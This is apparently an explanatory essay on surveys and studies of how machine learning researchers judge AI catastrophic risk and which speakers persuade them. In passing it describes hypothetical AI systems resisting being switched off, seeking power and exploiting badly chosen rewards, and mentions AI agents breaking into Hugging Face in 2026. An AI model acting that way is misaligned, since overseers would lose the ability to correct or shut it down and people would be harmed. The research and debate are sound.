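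AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied and that AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI by | Median chance of human extinction or similar |
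|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | – |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) here means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than the one in Müller and Bostrom's poll. The last column covers human extinction and any "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In 2016 AI Impacts asked only about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with extinction as an example, and the median answer was 5 per cent.

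The forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023, respondents asked for the year by which HLMI had an even chance of arriving gave a combined answer of 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. A third group was asked when machines could do every occupation, and their combined date was 2116, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The dates therefore deserve little trust. The shift towards earlier dates is more credible, because AI Impacts asked the same questions in the same mixture each time.

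### Russell's argument as a survey question

Russell set out his argument in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a 2014 essay for the website Edge. The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell wrote that the main worry about advanced AI was its ability to make good decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He also made the points about misspecified objectives and instrumental goals that he later repeated in his TED talk.

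He also gave a mathematical reason why a small omission can do great harm. If an objective covers only some of the things a machine can affect, the machine will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a factory has 100 hours of labour to divide between production and cleaning up its waste. People value each hour of production at 1, and they value *c* hours of cleaning at 10√*c*, so:

value to people = (100 − *c*) + 10√*c*

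The best plan is 25 hours of cleaning, which gives a value of 75 + 50 = 125. A machine told only to maximise production sets cleaning to zero, because each hour of cleaning reduces production. The value to people then falls to 100.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of the Russell question, which quotes this part of the essay and asks whether the argument points at an important problem. Respondents to the first three surveys chose from five answers, and the table combines the three weakest.

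| Survey | Moderately important, not important or not real | Very important | Among the most important in the field | Very important or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 61% | 34% | 5% | 39% |
| 2022 | 42% | 37% | 21% | 58% |
| 2023 | 46% | 41% | 13% | 54% |

Nearly all of the increase between 2016 and 2022 was in the strongest answer. That increase is probably too large to be chance, but chance could explain the fall in 2023. AI Impacts puts most questions to a random fraction of its respondents. In 2022, for example, only 149 people answered its general question about extinction. In a sample that size, chance alone can easily move a result of 58 per cent by eight points.

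A researcher could call the problem very important without expecting a catastrophe. Anyone who has watched a program exploit a badly chosen reward has seen a small version of the problem. The question also named Russell as the source of the argument, and some respondents may have given it more credit because it was his.

Other answers suggest that researchers accepted some parts of the speakers' case more readily than others. In 2023, 82 per cent thought it likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Of the ten other traits AI Impacts listed, the median respondent considered only "take actions to attain power" less likely than not. Although researchers became more receptive to Russell's point about objectives, their opinion of the intelligence explosion Bostrom had described hardly moved. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent saw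 a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI.

### Important, but not a priority

AI Impacts also asked how valuable it was to work on Russell's problem "today", compared with other problems in AI. In 2022, 27 per cent thought it more valuable, less than half the share who had called the problem at least very important. The figure had risen from about 8 per cent in 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey. In 2023 respondents again did not generally think the problem more valuable to work on than others.

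One likely reason is the problem's difficulty. In 2023, 57 per cent of respondents said it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. In the online discussion *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a reader quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that a problem is important only if somebody has "a reasonable attack" on it. Few physicists work on teleportation, for example, though it would be very useful. A researcher with three years of funding has good reason to think this way.

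The word "today" also matters because Ng and Bostrom disagreed about whether to start early. A high difficulty rating can support either side.

Researchers were much keener on safety research when asked about society's priorities. In 2023, 70 per cent said society should give it more priority, and Portfolio reports 72 per cent for 2024. But AI Impacts defined safety research broadly to include making algorithms easier to interpret and studying how to spread the benefits of AI, so respondents could want more of it without supporting work on Russell's problem.

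### What the dates rule out

AI Impacts ran its first survey in mid-2016, about a year after Bostrom's TED talk went online and around the time Sam Harris gave his. It finished the second before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Hinton left Google the following May. ChatGPT, Hinton's warnings, Yudkowsky's TED talk and the other warnings of 2023 therefore came too late to explain the rise from 39 to 58 per cent.

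A separate survey also found that much of the change came before ChatGPT. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68 per cent of machine learning researchers wanted AI safety to be given higher priority, compared with 47 per cent in the 2016 survey. Its definition of safety was broader still, including making systems more robust and trustworthy, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

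The talks by Harris, Russell and Tegmark and the Reith Lectures all fall between the surveys of 2016 and 2022, so they could have contributed to the rise. Many other developments in those six years could have too, including great improvements in AI systems, Russell's book on the subject, and the growing acceptance of safety as a research topic in machine learning. AI Impacts didn't ask respondents which talks they had watched, so nobody can separate these causes.

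People who choose to hear about AI risk may already be worried about it. Before a public event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome between 40 and 60 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median AI researcher put it at 5 per cent in 2023.

It is also possible that few researchers changed their minds. AI Impacts surveys recently published researchers rather than following the same people, and the field was growing quickly. It contacted 1,634 researchers in 2016 and about 4,271 in 2022. Suppose everyone in the earlier group was still publishing and their opinions had stayed the same. The share calling the problem very important or higher would still have risen to 58 per cent if about 70 per cent of the 2,637 newcomers gave those answers. Some newcomers might have seen talks by Bostrom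 or Russell as students, but the survey results don't show whether they did.

The autumn of 2023 is the best time to look for an effect of that year's warnings, but there is little sign of one. The Russell figure was slightly lower than in 2022, and the share of respondents who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The warnings may still have had an effect that these figures don't show. AI Impacts had just expanded its list from two publications to six, which could have hidden a change in opinion. This explanation is possible but weak, because Grace and colleagues found that the expansion had no notable effect on the results. The warnings might also have persuaded some researchers and irritated others, leaving the average unchanged.

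In a little over a year, respondents' forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years closer, but their estimates of the danger did not change sharply. Hinton and Bengio grew more alarmed as their own forecasts shortened, so they may not have been typical of machine learning researchers, at least in the first year.

### From 5 per cent to 10 per cent

Between 2023 and 2024, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. This may reflect only a small change of opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and the median can then jump when a few of them change their answers. Suppose that 52 people out of 100 answer 5 per cent or less, the other 48 answer 10 per cent or more, and the median is 5 per cent. If three people move from 5 to 10 per cent, the median becomes 10 per cent, but the average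 rises by only 0.15 of a percentage point.

The actual averages rose a little more than that. On the general question, the mean went from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Combining this with AI Impacts' two other versions of the question gives a mean of about 16.6 per cent in 2023 and 18.2 per cent in 2024. Researchers' concern had therefore increased somewhat, but it had not doubled. In the later survey, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

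In one version of the question, researchers estimated how likely it is that human inability to control advanced AI will cause extinction or similar. The median answer was 10 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, while the median for AI causing extinction in any way was 5 per cent. The first figure should not be higher than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so individual researchers may not have contradicted themselves, but a few words describing how a disaster might happen seem to have made it more believable. The same effect may make the talks more convincing, since a speaker with 15 minutes usually describes one way for things to go wrong.

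Support for slowing down did not grow as estimates of the danger rose. When asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 per cent of respondents chose a slower pace in 2023 and 34 per cent in 2024. But the share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5 to 9 per cent. In 2024, 34 per cent preferred faster progress.

AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024, 19 months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so they don't reflect the events of 2026. They also don't show whether the talks of 2023 had a delayed effect, because researchers had by then spent two years using much better models, and that alone could have made any of them more worried.

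### Objections to the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI who had signed the 2015 open letter, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and complained that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist.

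He is right that the question on extremely bad outcomes starts from that assumption, but the Russell question and the general question about extinction don't. Grace replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. About 95 per cent of people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit partway through.

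Dietterich's wider point, that the way a question is framed can suggest an answer, is harder to dismiss. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower if they had first seen examples of very unlikely events. Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers would be so easily swayed, partly because those who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher numbers. But people who already fear something are also likely to think about it more. A median of 5 or 10 per cent is good evidence that many researchers don't consider the risk negligible, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the risk's size.

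The low response rates are another concern. AI Impacts has links to the AI safety community, and worried researchers may be more likely to take part. Grace answers that only about 10 per cent of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median of 5 per cent as everyone else. An informal poll suggested that perhaps one in ten non-respondents had not taken part because of their opinions.

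If people who consider Russell's problem very important were 1.5 times as likely to reply as other people, correcting for this bias would lower the figures for 2016, 2022 and 2023 from 39, 58 and 54 per cent to about 30, 48 and 44 per cent. That would be a large bias, about the size of the difference Grace found between the average response rate and the rate for women. The pattern over time would still be the same. It would be in doubt only if the bias had changed between surveys, which is possible, since the response rate fell with every survey.

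The 2024 survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at academic conferences. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has released interviews with 12 current and former employees of these companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). The interviews can't make up for the survey's shortage of company researchers, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are overrepresented.

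### What other surveys found

O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), at University College London, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included an open question about their concerns. Portfolio reports that only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This can be consistent with AI Impacts' findings because the questions differ. A person who sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster can still think first of fake videos when asked what worries them. AI Impacts' respondents had similar priorities. In 2024, 83 per cent thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

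Grace considers the UCL survey weaker than her own, because only 4 per cent of the people it contacted replied and the team excluded about 20 per cent of the completed answers. She has an interest in the comparison, but the low response rate is a fair criticism. If both results are roughly right, many researchers will agree that AI could be catastrophic when asked, but few bring it up themselves.

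Researchers may also agree about the risk without knowing the arguments for it well. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the idea that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, which Russell illustrated with his coffee robot. Some of the experts may have known the idea without knowing its name, since speakers to the public seldom use the technical term. Even so, the figure is surprisingly low for a central step in the argument.

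Field also found that the experts he surveyed fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with the safety concepts he asked about. Learning the concepts may make people worry, or people who aren't worried may not bother to learn them, but it is impossible to tell which from a single survey of 111 people.

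The most recent results come from a smaller poll. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This matches a poll of 103 researchers by the technology site Cybernews, conducted from 1 to 9 October. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40 per cent of them wanted slower development and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt.

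About 38 per cent of respondents chose malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as the greatest danger of the next ten years, and 28 per cent chose economic and political disruption. Both came ahead of alignment, the concern about losing control of AI. Yet 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

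The 55 per cent who wanted to slow down or halt in the Cybernews poll are not directly comparable with the 34 per cent who preferred slower progress in December 2024. With 103 respondents, chance could move the Cybernews figure by about ten points, which isn't enough to explain the difference. But Cybernews asked specifically about the most advanced systems, and it accepted anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI, including unreviewed papers. It also ran the poll within a month of Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for slower progress. Researchers may well have become more cautious since 2024, but if so, those two events are much more recent possible reasons than a TED talk.

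## Which speakers and arguments machine learning researchers found convincing

The AI Impacts surveys roughly measure how many machine learning researchers take the risk seriously, but not who or what persuaded them. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, ran two projects in 2022 that offer better evidence about what persuades researchers. In one, researchers rated introductions to AI safety. In the other, Gates talked to researchers individually and asked them months later whether the conversation had made any difference.

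### Eight introductions, 28 researchers

Gates ran the rating study as a small pilot with the AI researcher Collin Burns. They picked authors at random from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences and showed them eight introductions, five written and three recorded as talks. The 28 researchers who took part scored the material from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The table lists the material by overall rank and gives its rank on each scale, where "=" means a tie.

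| Material | Author's background | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" (opening essays) | Machine learning professor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (talk) | Psychology and neuroscience | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | Language model researcher | 3= | 2= | 3 |
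| John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | Machine learning researcher, OpenAI co-founder | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | AI professor | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" (talk) | Alignment researcher | 6= | – | 4= |
| Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | Analyst at a charitable funder | 6= | 6= | 4= |
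| Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (talk) | Philosopher | 8 | 6= | 8 |

Researchers preferred technical material that machine learning researchers had written for their colleagues. In their written comments, several asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and any emphasis on fear or existential risk, and they wanted authors to be "realistic" and not "speculative". Andrew Ng had made a similar complaint about missing evidence in 2015. Sam Harris, by contrast, had told his TED audience that people were not alarmed enough.

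Russell's essay, which makes the argument he later gave at TED, ranked in the middle. The researchers agreed with it about as much as with Bowman's or Schulman's but found it less informative than Bowman's. The argument may have been familiar already by 2022, or an essay written before modern language models may have been of little use to people who built them.

Gates and Burns thought that Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, who ranked in the bottom three, had produced great material, and they believed most effective altruists agreed. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. People who already accept an argument are evidently poor judges of which version will appeal to a sceptical specialist.

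### Author or argument

The table gives only mixed support for the idea that researchers find other researchers more convincing. Four of the top five authors worked on machine learning or AI, and the philosopher came last. But Gates, who was not an AI researcher, came second, and Christiano, who had done influential technical work at OpenAI, came sixth.

Gates's talk succeeded even though it presents the case that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so the complaint about existential risk needs qualifying. The talk, published with a partial transcript in *Risks from Advanced AI* (Gates, 2022), also covers recent progress in AI and researchers' forecasts. It reports what other AI researchers had said in interviews, which may have made the subject feel less foreign. Some participants may also have been polite because they knew that Gates was running the survey and would be paying them, although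 Gates thought they had criticised the material freely.

Steinhardt's first place is even harder to interpret. His essays are mostly about how AI systems can change in kind as they grow, with little about catastrophe. One reader of the results pointed out that a piece unrelated to AI risk could have won, because Gates and Burns asked how much people liked and agreed with each piece, not whether it had changed their minds. A researcher might enjoy Steinhardt's essays and agree with them without doing anything differently. Carlsmith asked people to accept a much more disturbing conclusion, so one would expect more of them to reject it.

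The sample was also tiny. If scores on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of 28 scores has a margin of error of about half a point. Steinhardt's lead on every scale and Carlsmith's poor results are probably real, but the order in the middle could easily change with another 28 people. Three of the eight items were talks, but none was a TED talk, and researchers watched 48 minutes of Gates's and 37 minutes of Carlsmith's. The pilot therefore can't show whether Bostrom's jokes or Yudkowsky's six-minute talk would have done better or worse.

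### The same text under another name

An experimenter could isolate the effect of authority by giving researchers the same text under different names. In the online discussion of the pilot, a reader suggested testing this by crediting Cotra's article to people well respected in machine learning. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but doubted they would have the money, time or access to researchers needed for the test.

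A survey could test whether a speaker's name affects how convincing researchers find an argument without using false names, which would deceive the participants. The Russell question in the AI Impacts surveys names Russell as the source of the argument it quotes. Half the respondents could see the question as it stands, and the other half could see it without his name. Any difference beyond chance between the two halves would be the effect of the name. Adding a second argument that is more technical or more philosophical would show whether the name matters more for one kind of argument than for the other.

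This would take far more than 28 people. Suppose 50 per cent of researchers call the problem very important without the name and 60 per cent do so with it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, each group needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384 people

Filling two such groups would take about 7,700 invitations at the 10 per cent response rate of the latest AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts sent far more than that in 2023, so an organisation that already runs these surveys could run the experiment. It would measure only a first reaction, so the experimenter would have to ask again some months later to find out whether the effect lasts.

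### Ninety-seven conversations

Some months later, in February and March 2022, Gates asked again, this time without a comparison group, interviewing 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Ninety-two had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and acquaintances had recommended the other five.

Gates presented machine learning researchers with two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. For each argument, 55 researchers agreed at some point in the conversation, but this count is generous because many of them also called the argument invalid at another point.

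Researchers who rejected the first argument often expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of development, or to catch it by testing systems before release. Some said that perfect alignment wasn't necessary, or that people have badly aligned goals too and society copes. Their most common objections to the second argument were that nobody would design an objective that led to such behaviour, and that people or other AI systems would supervise the system. Another 17 were more worried about misuse.

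Grady Booch and Steven Pinker had also relied on testing, and Bostrom's example of the machine that makes people smile is a reply to the researchers as well. Researchers who raise the objection about design miss the speakers' point about instrumental goals, unless they mean that engineers should look for objectives that don't produce such goals. Russell is looking for such objectives too, so these researchers may agree with him more than they or he realise.

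Among computer vision researchers, 57 per cent never accepted the first argument, compared with 30 per cent of those in reinforcement learning, who train systems by rewarding them. Reinforcement learning researchers probably see more programs exploit a badly chosen reward. But each group had only about 19 people, and Gates, in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, called the comparisons between fields chaotic and warned readers not to trust them.

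Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51 per cent) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

That is a remarkable response to an hour's conversation, but "a lasting effect" needn't mean more concern about AI. Of the people who accepted the first argument during the interview, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else. Some sceptics may have moved towards Gates's position, while others may have found better reasons for their own. Gates also didn't ask what new actions the 12 had taken, which could range from reading a paper to changing a research programme.

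Thirteen researchers said in the interview that they might be interested in working on alignment, but none of them later reported doing anything new. The best predictor of a lasting effect that Gates found was whether people said at the time that the interview had changed their mind about something (a correlation of 0.49). Of the 58 people who answered that question, 24 said it had. But Gates had tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved or annoyed, so this proportion overstates how often minds changed.

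Researchers were rarely concerned about AI risk unless they believed advanced AI would eventually arrive. Thirty said at some point that it never would, but nine of them also estimated when it might. Gates checked the order in four of these cases, and each time the estimate came after the denial, as if the researcher had reconsidered. This fits what Bengio and Hinton said about changing their own minds.

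Like the pilot, the interviews don't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the person making it. Gates thought that being friendly, knowing the arguments well and having a post at Stanford probably helped.

### What worked on academics

Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, describes 100 to 200 conversations he had as a student, many of them in Tübingen, Germany. Most were with doctoral students, and they ranged from brief chats beside a poster to invited talks. He kept no systematic record, so the account is his personal impression, but it closely matches the comments in the pilot.

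Hobbhahn found that people took him less seriously if he began with human extinction, and were more interested if he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing how a neural network reaches its answers. Extinction often came up, but only after about half an hour of discussion. When a reader pointed out that Hobbhahn's own poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes", he replied that the order and tone were what mattered. He added that a speaker who admits that experts are uncertain is more persuasive than one who announces that everyone will die.

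Hobbhahn also noticed that doctoral students and postdocs tended to ignore a blog post but would read a paper, even one that nobody had reviewed. This looks like an effect of source credibility, the influence of a claim's source on whether people believe it, though papers are also usually more careful than blog posts. Hobbhahn thought that listeners might also have trusted him more as he became more senior. But the conversations also became easier as AI improved and more respected academics took up the subject, so he couldn't tell how much each cause contributed.

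Hobbhahn found that postdocs and professors were the quickest to dismiss the problem. He suggested that this was because their status depended on their present work and they had seen many waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. Gates, however, found that researchers who accepted both arguments tended to have more highly cited work and to come from higher-ranked universities. Neither result is secure, because Hobbhahn had met only a handful of professors and Gates had tested many possible correlations. Both could still be true, since a successful young researcher can be at a famous university without being a professor.

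Politics may also affect which arguments academics find convincing. In a comment on Hobbhahn's post, a teacher who had discussed AI risk with 30 to 50 academics wrote that those on the left responded more to concerns about unemployment and bias, libertarians to censorship and military misuse, and conservatives to the risk of extinction.

Even academics who agreed that the problem was serious rarely did anything about it. Hobbhahn thought this understandable, because a doctoral student who changes subject may struggle to publish. Some preferred to describe their existing research as safety work, and he admitted he had done the same. He eventually stopped trying to convert people. Instead, he explained why some researchers were worried and suggested problems close to the person's existing work. For example, someone who trained neural networks might study how to interpret them.

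### Conversation and broadcast

A TED speaker has to start describing the catastrophe within minutes, can't find out what each listener works on, and seldom hears listeners' objections.

Conversations take a lot of time, however. Gates spent between 65 and 97 hours talking to researchers, or between five and eight hours for each one who reported a new action. If 5,000 machine learning researchers watched a TED talk, it would match the interviews if about one in 400 of them did something new because of it. Nobody has measured whether any talk achieves that. A conversation is more likely to influence a given researcher, but one successful broadcast might still influence as many researchers as a year of conversations, or more.

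A later attempt to hold such conversations on a larger scale ended for lack of money. Arkose, a non-profit that introduced experienced machine learning professionals to AI safety, held calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average. Only 52 per cent of participants gave feedback, and 78 per cent of those said the call had sped up their involvement in the field. That is about 126 people, or 41 per cent of everyone Arkose spoke to.

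They were also an unusual group to begin with, since only 2.3 per cent of the 200 to 500 professionals Arkose invited each week responded. Talk audiences are self-selected too, but a talk could still make someone willing to accept an invitation like Arkose's months later. If so, a survey would probably record the influence of the call but not that of the talk.

### How alignment researchers entered the field

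A survey could look for such an effect by asking people who now work on alignment how they first became interested, and counting talks separately from books, articles and friends. No large survey appears to have done this.

The closest evidence comes from a project at Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety work, in which an interviewer asked only eleven people how they entered the field. Three named Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as particularly important to their decision, and three named writing by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Alex Turner read the book in 2017, during a doctorate in AI, and changed his research subject and supervisor. Ondrej Bajgar took up machine learning after reading a long article on the blog *Wait But Why*. In these accounts, Bostrom brought people into the field through a dense book rather than through his talk, which millions watched.

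The eleven weren't a random sample, and one of them was Gates, who asked readers not to count them as a safety researcher. The question in the summary was also about "influential reading", which might lead people to forget a video. Some of the eleven could have picked up the book because of a talk.

The host of a podcast on alignment listed talks separately when he asked people how useful they had found various resources. He added up the scores, so a resource did well if many people had used it or if its users rated it highly. Among those paid to work on technical alignment, conversations with alignment researchers scored 28, talks by alignment researchers 26 and *Superintelligence* 23, which are too close to rank with confidence. These people clearly valued talks, but a talk by an alignment researcher may be a technical seminar for people already in the field, and someone can find it useful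 long after deciding to join.

### Experiments on the public

Experiments on the general public are easier to run than experiments on researchers, but they can't replace them, because researchers know the technology and have careers at stake. A search for randomised experiments on the public from 2024 to 2026 that vary the source of a warning about AI risk also found none, though several studies come close.

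Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether a message's stated author affects how persuasive it is, though on public policy rather than AI risk. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message and varied what people were told about who wrote it. The labels made no significant difference to how far the message changed opinions. However, a well-known scientist such as Geoffrey Hinton might have more influence than the unnamed "policy expert" in the study, and listeners may care more about the source when a claim is harder to judge.

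*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) varied the message instead. Among 1,063 respondents, warnings about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The machine learning researchers in Gates and Burns's pilot also disliked a focus on existential risk, but probably for other reasons. They complained about speculation and a lack of evidence, whereas members of the public may find it easier to imagine losing their jobs.

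*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a newspaper story about Hinton's departure from Google among its materials, but it is about the effect of describing AI in human terms, not the effect of Hinton's name.

The Harvard event of March 2026 comes closest to testing the effect of a public talk on loss of control. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, roughly the length of a TED talk, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome, if AI development goes largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and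 none lowered it. Two of the ten who described their knowledge as expert lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

The pattern is plausible, since newcomers have more to learn from an introduction. But two people are very weak evidence that experts became less worried, and "experts" here meant people who knew the arguments about AI risk, not people who worked in machine learning. There was no comparison group, Soares and Kestin analysed the results of their own event, and some of the audience may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The audience also answered the second survey the same evening, so the results don't show what they believed a month later.

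A scientist's title may also matter less to the public than the researchers' requests in the pilot suggest. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) surveyed a national panel of American adults, who saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. If the same is true of individual speakers, "AI researcher" could be the best introduction at NeurIPS but less helpful on television.

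## When a scientist's authority counts as evidence

Someone who has never trained a neural network can't check most of what Geoffrey Hinton says about one, and has to decide how far to trust him. Knowing which speakers people do trust doesn't settle this, because people can trust the wrong ones. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between specialists who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence:

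1. The arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Credentials, and what other experts think of them.
4. Interests and biases.
5. Track records.

### What a listener can check alone

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if outsiders can. Most of the talks contain both kinds. Hinton's suggestion that backpropagation learns better than the brain does is esoteric. Sam Harris's conversion of a million weeks of thinking into roughly 20,000 years is exoteric. Stuart Russell's claim that a robot can't fetch coffee after someone has switched it off is more or less exoteric too. Listeners can look for flaws in that argument themselves, so knowing that Russell wrote the textbook adds little. His authority matters more when he says he could prove a theorem but has no time to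 show the proof.

A novice can also learn from how experts argue. If one expert can answer every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other can't answer any in return, Goldman thinks the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't judge the answers. He warns against relying on a quick, smooth delivery, because speakers can be coached to have one. TED talks offer very little evidence of this kind, because Chris Anderson is the only person on stage who argues with the speaker, and he does so only occasionally.

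### Five endorsements or one argument

How much agreement among experts is worth depends on how they came to agree. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI poses a serious risk of loss of control. Suppose also that a scientist is twice as likely to endorse this claim if it is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of endorsement if the claim is true / chance of endorsement if it is false)

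A belief of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. One endorsement doubles those odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 2 in 11, or about 18 per cent.

| What the listener hears | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One endorsement | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Five independent endorsements | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| One endorsement, which four others repeat | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| One endorsement, with four partly independent ones | 4.1 to 9 | 32% |
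| One endorsement and an equally weighty denial | 1 to 9 | 10% |

Goldman's example of mere repetition is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of less devoted followers. If a second scientist would agree with the first 80 per cent of the time whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the second scientist's agreement doesn't change the odds that the claim is true.

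Most real experts fall between the follower and the independent witness. In the partly independent case in the table, each of the four would agree with the first speaker 90 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 75 per cent of the time if it is false. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.2.

The speakers on AI risk were far from independent. Harris borrowed his alien message analogy from Russell, Max Tegmark borrowed his rocket metaphor from Jaan Tallinn, and nearly all of them used the argument about instrumental goals. But someone who accepts an argument after looking hard for objections still adds some evidence, because they might have found a fatal one. Russell had examined the argument closely enough to build a mathematical model of the off switch. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds about timing for different reasons, so their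 views are fairly independent evidence about how soon human-level AI may arrive. Their views on whether a machine would seek control are much less independent, since both relied on an argument that was already well known.

The calculation also assumes that the listener would have heard from these scientists regardless of what they believed. TED chooses its speakers, and among thousands of AI researchers an organiser could find five worried ones even if the worry were groundless. Five warnings selected this way are much weaker evidence than five answers from researchers picked at random. The AI Impacts surveys, despite their faults, are therefore a better guide to expert opinion than a group of famous speakers.

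### Building and forecasting

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, which is strong evidence that they know how to make such networks learn. The networks' effects on the world also depend on what companies build, what customers want and how governments respond. In 1900 a good engine designer could have said a lot about how fast cars would go, but had no special knowledge of the suburbs or traffic deaths that would follow.

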